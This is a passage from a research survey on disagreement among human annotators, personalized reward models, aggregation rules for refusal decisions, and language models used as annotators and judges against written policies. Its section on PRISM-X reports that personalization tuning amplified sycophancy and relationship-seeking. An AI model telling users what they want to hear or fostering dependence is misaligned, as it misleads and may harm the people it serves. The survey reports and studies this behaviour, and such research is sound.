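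They also asked 18 content moderators to compose juries. The proportion of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the proportion of non-White annotators in the dataset, and the juries' verdicts differed from the standard model's on 14 percent of comments. The change in membership may not explain all of the differing verdicts, because the two models also differ in accuracy. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of annotators would separate the two effects.

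### Inferring a user's preferences from a few choices

Both of these methods model people who labeled the training data. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) summarize a new user's preferences with a hidden variable, a short list of numbers. One network estimates this variable, and the uncertainty of the estimate, from a few of the user's comparisons. A second network, the reward model, scores answers using both the text and the variable. They train the two networks together, so that some of a user's choices help predict the others.

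Suppose there are only two types of user, each making up half of all users. The first type chooses the more detailed answer 80 percent of the time, and the second chooses it 20 percent of the time. A new user chooses the detailed answer in three of four comparisons. The probability of these choices is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 for the first type and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.006 for the second. The probability that the user belongs to the first type is therefore 94 percent, and the chance that they will choose the detailed answer in the next comparison rises from 50 to 76 percent. The real method learns the types from the data and allows for users in between.

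To test their reward model on language, Poddar and colleagues constructed two artificial users, one that always chose the more helpful answer and one that always chose the more honest answer. After the researchers removed pairs on which the two agreed, a standard reward model predicted 49.8 percent of choices and theirs predicted 74.8 percent. The standard model could hardly do better than chance, since the users disagreed about every remaining pair. With four artificial users, the figures were 53.5 and 61.5 percent. Real people agree about many answers and do not always choose consistently.

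### Separate rewards for groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward model for each group without knowing in advance which annotators belong to it. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its annotators' choices, and repeats. Verheyen and Storms used much the same method to sort their students into groups with different criteria. MaxMin-RLHF then tunes the language model by repeatedly finding the group whose reward is currently lowest and improving the answers for that group. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that average as low as possible.

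In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with contrasting preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70 percent of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times larger, that share fell to 42 percent.

Chakraborty and colleagues then tuned a language model with each method and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untuned model's. The model tuned with separate rewards won 57.5 percent of comparisons for one group and 60.0 percent for the other. They had learned the separate rewards from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a model tuned on a single reward from equal groups, which won 56.0 and 52.0 percent. When the groups were split ten to one, the single-reward model won 55.1 and 45.1 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so even the eight-point difference between 60.0 and 52.0 percent could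 be due to chance.

The method also requires identifying the worst-off group, but comparisons alone aren't enough to do this because they don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale. A developer would first have to set a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the untuned model.

### Tests on real disagreement

Recent studies have tried similar methods on real people's labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with each other, then models each group instead of each person. On several datasets of subjective labels, this worked better than training on majority votes. It also worked better than modeling every annotator, and used fewer resources. Pooling similar people gives each part of the model more labels to learn from. That would help even if people's views varied continuously, so the result doesn't show that annotators fall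 into distinct groups.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) avoids separate camps by describing each user as a mixture of shared rewards:

reward for a user = a₁ × reward 1 + a₂ × reward 2 + …

If the first reward favors brevity and the second favors warmth, one user might have weights of 1 and 0.2, and another −0.5 and 1. The researchers learned the shared rewards from many people and then needed only a few choices from a new user to estimate that user's weights. They used the original choices of PRISM's 1,500 participants, but had a language model judge whether users would prefer the resulting answers.

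*PRISM-X* (2026) had real people make that judgment. Without knowing which model had written which answer, they consistently preferred models tuned on PRISM's preference data. This could be because the models were fitted to the individual or because they were tuned on human preferences in general. Giving some people a model tuned for someone else would separate the two explanations. *PRISM-X* also warns that tuning amplified sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and relationship-seeking. People may like these traits in a short test but be worse off after months of use.

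### Predicting individual harm ratings

PluriHarms allows a more direct test because all 100 participants rated the same 150 prompts. Li and colleagues fitted each method on 100 of the prompts and tested it on the other 50. They compared two specialized safety models, WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst, with general models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families.

They personalized the general models in two ways. In the first, they put a person's ratings of the 100 prompts into the model's input and asked it to predict that person's rating of a new prompt. In the second, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of the values that seemed to explain the person's ratings, then made predictions from the list alone. For SafetyAnalyst, which breaks a prompt down into possible harms and benefits, they adjusted the weight of each feature to fit the person's ratings.

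| Model | Information used | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The prompt only | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Everyone's average ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | List of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | The person's own ratings | 19.6 |
| SafetyAnalyst | Everyone's average ratings | 36.1 |
| SafetyAnalyst | The person's own ratings | 31.1 |
| WildGuard | The prompt only, as a probability of harm | 36.4 |
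| WildGuard | The prompt only, as a yes/no label | 40.3 |
| Random guessing | None | 38.6 |

WildGuard's yes/no labels did worse than random guessing, because a prediction of 0 or 100 is far from any rating near the middle of the scale. Using a person's own ratings instead of everyone's averages reduced GPT-4.1's error by 23 percent. GPT-5 had an error of 19.5, no better than GPT-4.1's.

Li and colleagues think personalization works because a model can learn how much weight each person gives to different harms. Correcting for how strict each person is overall might achieve much of the same gain. If the errors are normally distributed, removing consistent differences in strictness with a standard deviation of about 20 points would reduce the average error from 25.4 to 19.6. Adjusting a shared prediction by how far each person usually rates above or below the average would test this, but the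 study doesn't include that comparison.

Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. People's ratings of two nearly equivalent PluriHarms prompts about finding weaknesses in an app differed about as much as they would if each rating varied at random by 17 points. On prompts like these, a perfect model of each person's usual rating would still miss by about 14 points on average.

### Five ratings and four rules

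Even perfect predictions don't settle what an AI system should do when people disagree. Suppose five people rate the harm of answering a prompt at 20, 30, 40, 90 and 95. The developer wants the system to refuse if the combined rating is above 50, and counts any individual rating above 50 as an objection.

| Rule | Result | Decision | Harm level above which the rule refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55 | Refuse | 55 |
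| Median | 40 | Answer | 70 |
| Majority at a cut-off of 50 | 2 of 5 object | Answer | 70 |
| Block if anyone objects | 2 people object | Refuse | 15 |

The last column assumes that the five people differ only in strictness. For example, they could all see the harm as 60 but have thresholds of 90, 80, 70, 20 and 15. If each person's rating is 50 plus the harm minus their threshold, this gives exactly the ratings above. As long as no ratings are cut off at the ends of the scale, using the mean is equivalent to applying the average threshold, 55, to everyone. Using the median or the majority vote is equivalent to applying the middle person's threshold, 70, and using the last rule is equivalent to applying the strictest person's, 15.

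If the five also have different criteria, no single threshold describes their views, but each rule still gives all of them the same decision. Jury learning also gives every user the same decision, so a developer who gives more seats to strict jurors lowers the threshold for everyone. But it lets other people see and challenge the choice of jurors.

The rules also respond differently to extreme ratings and to mistakes. If the person who gave 95 had given 65, the mean would be 49 and the system would answer, but the other three rules' decisions would not change. Blocking whenever anyone objects becomes stricter as more people vote. If each person has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a harmless prompt by mistake, five people will block it 23 percent of the time and 100 people 99 percent of the time.

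### Several acceptable answers

People who prefer different answers may still find both acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which someone could date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A forced choice between the two would record a disagreement even if everyone accepted both.

The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge three AI answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. Participants could accept any number of answers. For 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. One prompt, for instance, was about colleagues divided over showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A developer who kept only the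 most accepted answer would discard the second one.

The figure of 79 percent shows that participants found most of the answers acceptable, but not that the answers reflected distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65 percent of the answers they judged. If every judgment had been an independent draw with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, although the paper gives only a few examples.

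Choosing one of two acceptable answers doesn't harm a user who would have been happy with either. The researchers describe a problem that builds up over many conversations if tuning always favors the same viewpoint and the others disappear. They therefore want training to preserve the whole set of acceptable answers, which personalization and separate group rewards don't guarantee.

### Plurality as an end in itself

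Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers first treated variation in labels as noise and then as a signal that could improve models. They argue that developers should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it expresses the plurality of human values. On this view, a developer should keep the variation even if hard labels produced a more accurate model.

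They recommend recruiting annotators who reflect the target population, publishing each annotator's labels, and collecting ratings as well as comparisons. Where only one decision is possible, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions. An AI system could likewise explain the opposing views alongside its decision.

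The argument is strongest when labels express values, but not all variation in labels does. One of their own examples asks whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a statement that technological advances generally do. Of 100 annotators, 82 thought it followed, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. They read the relationship between electronics and technology differently, and it isn't obvious why respect for human values would require preserving that disagreement. The disagreement could still be useful to a developer who wants to know that the sentence is ambiguous.

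### Weak groups and sparse data

Demographic groups predict individuals' ratings poorly, although modeling people by group would be easy. In the jury experiment, information about annotators' groups reduced the standard model's error by only a tenth, and traits explained about 2 percent of the variance in PluriHarms. Supporters of jury learning can reply that it uses groups only to choose jurors. It predicts each juror's rating separately, so two women on the same jury can disagree.

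Group membership can matter for fairness even when it predicts individuals' ratings poorly. The standard toxicity model's error was 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, nearly closing the gap between the two groups.

Modeling individuals takes many labels from each person. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested their method on emotion labels from 82 annotators, some of whom had never marked a given emotion as present in the training data. The model with a separate output for each annotator did worse than the majority-label model on four of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of six, though the differences were small. In PluriHarms, participants took a median of 65 minutes to complete the questionnaires and rate all the prompts,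 far longer than most users would accept.

Choosing questions more carefully may reduce the burden on annotators. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many comparisons when they chose the most informative ones. In PluriHarms, giving a model 10 or 20 of a person's ratings worked better when the ratings were for prompts similar to the new one. But the researchers selected those from 100 ratings the person had already given, so this saved participants no time.

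### Protecting third parties

An answer can harm people other than the user who asked for it. A user may see no harm in instructions for opening a locked car, but the car's owner bears the risk. If a system refused only what its user considered harmful, it would give other people the least protection from users who didn't care about them. A malicious user could also pretend to be very lenient when answering the personalization questions.

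Developers could personalize length, tone and how the model handles risks that fall mainly on the user, but use the same threshold for everyone when others could be harmed. This would not fully solve the problem, because people also disagree about which risks affect only the user. Poddar and colleagues argue that not adapting to users is also dangerous, because a model trained on conflicting objectives can be easier to trick into unsafe answers.

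Personalization may also weaken safety by accident. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes a "personalization tax", in which performance on safety and reasoning fell on two datasets after personalized training and stayed stable on a third. Developers therefore need to retest a personalized model's safety, even if they only meant to change its style.

### Preserving errors

A model that represents every annotator's view may also reproduce their mistakes. Random slips are a smaller problem than consistent mistakes if each person has labeled many texts, because a model can't predict the slips from the text and they tend to average out. With few labels per person, the model may fit these slips as if they were personal preferences.

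Consistent mistakes are harder to deal with. An annotator who misreads the guidelines the same way every time looks like someone with a distinctive view, and an annotator-specific output will reproduce the misreading. If the task is to apply a written policy, this makes the labels worse.

Xu and colleagues reply that errors differ from real variation, and that better training, instructions and interfaces can reduce errors without suppressing variation. They acknowledge that nobody can yet separate the two reliably. They also write that less than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from pure annotation error, but this figure seems to rely on Zhang and colleagues' "Errors" category, which covers the AI's mistakes rather than the annotators'.

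Asking annotators to explain their labels would reveal some consistent misreadings that repeating the question would not. A developer could then correct misunderstandings of the policy while keeping labels from annotators who understood the question and disagreed.

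## Tests of language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labeling that people used to do. Even if a model always matched the majority's answer, its labels would not show which texts are borderline or which ones people dispute. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether models rank items as people do, where the models' thresholds lie, and whether models can predict when people will disagree.

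### Typicality in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 open language models with human ratings from classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. When the researchers grouped the items by embedding, the groups matched the human categories fairly well, scoring up to about 0.55 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

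Within categories, embeddings matched people's typicality ratings poorly. If embeddings reflected typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, this closeness correlated with the ratings at less than 0.2, though BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 0.38. A single person would do better. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.45, the middle of the range Barsalou found, one person's ratings should correlate with a large group's average at about 0.67 (the square root of 0.45).

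Models might still rate typicality well if asked. These correlations come from the input layer, where a word has the same embedding in every context. The later layers that separated the categories best gave even weaker correlations, but closeness between two embeddings is only one way a model could store typicality. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

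### Nine models on the hate speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate 5,990 comments using the ten questions from Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech survey. They then fitted the many-facet Rasch model to these ratings alone. The order of the comments on the resulting scale correlated at 0.916 with their order on the scale from human ratings.

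The models can evidently rank comments by degree. But the comments range from supportive to genocidal, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. If the random differences between the two scales are equally large across the whole range, the correlation would fall to about 0.6 among comments with a third of the overall spread. The spread among borderline comments is closer to this than to the full range.

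To compare thresholds, Sachdeva and Boudol placed the models on the human scale using 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. The estimates ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to below −1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Where an annotator with a threshold of 0 would say yes half the time, GPT-5.4 would say yes 54 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 120B, at −0.76, 68 percent. Across a set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds (correlation 0.52).

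The gap between models and people depended on the question, so a developer could not remove it by correcting only for a lower threshold. All nine models answered yes to the overall hate speech question more readily than their thresholds predicted, and generally answered yes less readily to the questions about dehumanizing, violence and genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65 percent of people called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it called for violence, but 75 percent of people also said it called for genocide, compared with one model.

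Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally than people do, but treat almost any negative language near a mention of an identity group as hate speech, perhaps because of safety training. If so, the models differ from people in their criteria as well as their thresholds. Relative to the human scores, all nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than other comments, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

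The order of the questions also affected some models. Putting the genocide question first and the mildest question last lowered GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer by a factor of 1.84, which would reduce a 50 percent chance to 35 percent. The effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable models.

### What agreement among models leaves open

When a scale with five answers works properly, each step up, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", should require a more hateful comment than the step before. The steps estimated from the models' answers followed no consistent order for the questions about dehumanizing, violence and genocide.

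A simpler scale might have three answers (disagree, neither, agree), with steps at −1 and 1. A rater with a threshold of 0 would then choose "neither" 58 percent of the time for a comment at 0 on the hatefulness scale. If the two steps are swapped, the figure drops to 16 percent, and "neither" is no longer the most likely answer for any comment. A developer then learns little from a "neither" about how hateful the comment is. People had similar trouble with these three questions, so the problem isn't limited to models.

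Krippendorff's alpha among the nine models was 0.758 for the violence question, above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. But alpha measures only whether raters give similar answers to the same comment, not whether they use the whole scale. If all nine models jumped from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same point, alpha would be 1, even though they never used the three answers in between.

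A high alpha can also hide a bias that all the models share, as a comparison of four of the questions suggests:

| Question | Alpha among people | Alpha among models | Average weighted kappa between a model and the median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models agreed with each other more on the overall hate speech question than on almost any other, but they agreed with people less on it than on any of the other nine questions. A developer who looked only at agreement among models would have considered this one of the most reliable labels. Condorcet's argument for majority vote assumes that annotators make independent errors, but models trained on much the same text may not. If nine models always gave the same answer, their majority vote would be no more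 accurate than one model's answer.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) are more optimistic in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same written rules as three human coders to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All but one older model agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other mostly on texts that also divided the coders, and clarifying a vague rule increased agreement both among people and between people and models. The researchers conclude that unclear texts and rules cause much of the disagreement, and they recommend using disagreement among models to choose texts for human review.

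This is good evidence that models and people find the same texts difficult. But a model can agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still use a different threshold. Suppose two coders each label 40 of 100 texts positive and disagree about 20. A model that labels 60 texts positive, including every text that either coder did, also disagrees with each coder about 20. Each pair agrees on 80 percent of the texts, yet the model labels 1.5 times as many positive as either coder does. Another limitation is that the human coders were the paper's three authors, who had drafted the rules with the help of GPT-5.5, though the main findings held for three studies with their original rules.

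### Predicting how people will split

A developer can ask a model what share of annotators would give each answer, instead of using the model's own answer as the label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers from HelpSteer2. The emotion task was split into three, for a total of five datasets.

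The study compared models trained in two ways. DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it learned to reason at length from verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check. The other models had the same base models but were trained with RLHF, and they answered either directly or after some step-by-step reasoning. Model sizes ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

The R1 models did worst where people varied most. On items where between a third and a half of annotators had rejected the majority's label, they did better than the RLHF models in only 18 percent of 50 matched comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. The average errors on these items, across all five datasets and model sizes, were:

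| Model | Error without worked examples | Error with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 26 points | 24 points |
| RLHF, step-by-step reasoning | 21 points | 24 points |
| R1 | 25 points | 26 points |

Reasoning helped the RLHF models when they had no worked examples, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. In that setting, the R1 models also did slightly better than RLHF models that answered directly.

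The test also favors predictions close to 50 percent. Because the researchers chose items with nearly even splits, a program that always answered "50 percent" would be off by at most 17 points, less than any of the averages in the table. On randomly chosen items, the R1 models came closer to the actual shares in 62 percent of comparisons, though they were no better at identifying the items people disputed. They may make more extreme predictions, which would reduce their error on clear items but increase it on contested ones.

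Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart made different predictions. In 85 percent of them, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model considered annotators' different backgrounds. That assumption would suit prescriptive labeling, where people apply a written policy, better than descriptive labeling, where they give their own views.

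Much smaller models trained on thousands of human labels often predicted disagreement better than the large models did. On randomly chosen hate speech posts, one small model's predicted variance correlated with the actual variance at 0.55, compared with average correlations of 0.36 to 0.42 for the large models. On HelpSteer2, however, the correlations were only 0.00 and 0.02 for the two small models and 0.23 for the best large model. Zhang and colleagues' reward models also had limited success at detecting disagreements in HelpSteer2, so these may be hard to predict from the text with any method.

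Results for newer reasoning models are more favorable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, on inference questions with 100 human answers each. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers before and after reasoning. For six of the seven models, reasoning brought these probabilities closer to the shares of people who chose each answer on all three datasets, even in some cases where it made the model's top answer less accurate.

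Chen and colleagues then inserted one model's reasoning into another. The source of the reasoning accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in accuracy. On one dataset, however, it accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched people's answers, while the model that received the reasoning accounted for 83 percent. They conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but has little effect on the probabilities of the others.

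These percentages describe differences between sources of reasoning, not the total effect of reasoning. If every model's reasoning improved the match by the same amount, the source would account for none of the variation, even if that improvement were large. None of the seven models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the largest current models might behave differently.

### Choosing a winner on disputed pairs

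Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare two answers, both to evaluate other models and to produce training labels. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who identified the diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tested a widely used prompt for such judges. The prompt allows ties, so the judge could have declared one when people were divided.

| Pairs | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
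|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Annotators mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often when people disagreed, but the seven-point difference could be due to chance. The judge did identify many ties, as the single-score reward models had.

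A human annotator would usually pick a winner on these pairs too, so the judge isn't necessarily wrong to pick one. But its verdict is misleading if a developer treats it as the opinion of people in general. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, its labels also contain no disagreement for a reward model to learn from.

On disputed pairs that involved refusals, the judge had clear preferences:

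| Answer's feature | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the user asked, while the other answer refuses | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Refuses and encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Refuses and proposes a solution | 73% | 22% | 4% |
| Refuses and criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Refuses and plainly states that it can't comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

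In the last four rows, the other answer was a refusal without the feature. Refusals that offer help or criticism are probably longer than a bare statement of inability, and earlier research has found that model judges favor longer answers. The judge may therefore have been rewarding length rather than these features.

Because of such preferences, a system can score badly for following its developer's policy. A developer might decide, for instance, that its system should refuse whenever a substantial minority would object. Zhang and colleagues found that on the 21 divisive WildBench prompts that some AI models answered and others refused, the benchmark's own judge always preferred the answer that complied. When a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, its response lost in five of six cases.

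### Applying a written specification

A developer can try to avoid these hidden preferences by giving the judge a written policy. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently models apply such a policy in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. For example, a request for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters, with no moral lesson, sets responsible creativity against moral instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave.

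Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses, and kappa across all three was 0.42. The requests were deliberately difficult, and the researchers chose many of them because AI models answered them very differently, so these figures don't apply to ordinary use.

Different thresholds alone can't explain the disagreement. If Claude and o3 had ranked the responses identically and applied their thresholds exactly, Claude would have flagged everything o3 flagged, plus another 12.6 percent of all responses. They disagreed on 32.5 percent, so o3 flagged about 10 percent of all responses that Claude did not flag.

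The judges' explanations suggest they applied different criteria. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude considered the curriculum inaccurate because it left out established science, while o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. When another response explained how banks assess loans, o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, but Claude found the educational framing sufficient. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation rather than oversights. As with human annotators, though, one verdict per judge isn't enough to tell whether the judge would decide the same way again.

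People also disagree when they apply the Model Spec. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people and several models judged 60 responses against individual statements from it. Each person agreed with the models, on average, at least as much as with the other people. All the kappas were low, partly because most of the responses complied.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five open models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to find which rules cause the most disagreement. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. A low rate of individual dissent could produce this result. If five judges each independently departed from a shared answer 13 percent of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in half of all cases. But for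 two rules, one about equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, the models were divided in more than 85 percent of conversations, which would require each judge to depart from the shared answer about a third of the time.

Some of this disagreement may come from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. Under the original constitution, a judge picks which of two responses "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". They changed this to a requirement that a response "must support and encourage" these things. The original comparison needs no threshold, but under the new rule a judge has to decide how much support is enough, even in a conversation about something unrelated, such as a spreadsheet formula.

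For the five rules with the most disagreement, He and colleagues also told the models how to interpret the text, for example by following its literal wording or by considering its purpose. The models usually agreed more when given such an instruction, though some instructions helped with only certain rules. In a separate experiment, rewriting ambiguous rules also made judgments more consistent.

Models can label more consistently without having found the right interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A court gives reasons for its decision, which people can criticize or appeal. A language model's answer can look like a fact about the word "vehicle" and hide the other reading. A developer who instructs every judge to read a safety rule literally has also chosen between two readings, and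 the resulting labels won't show the rejected one.
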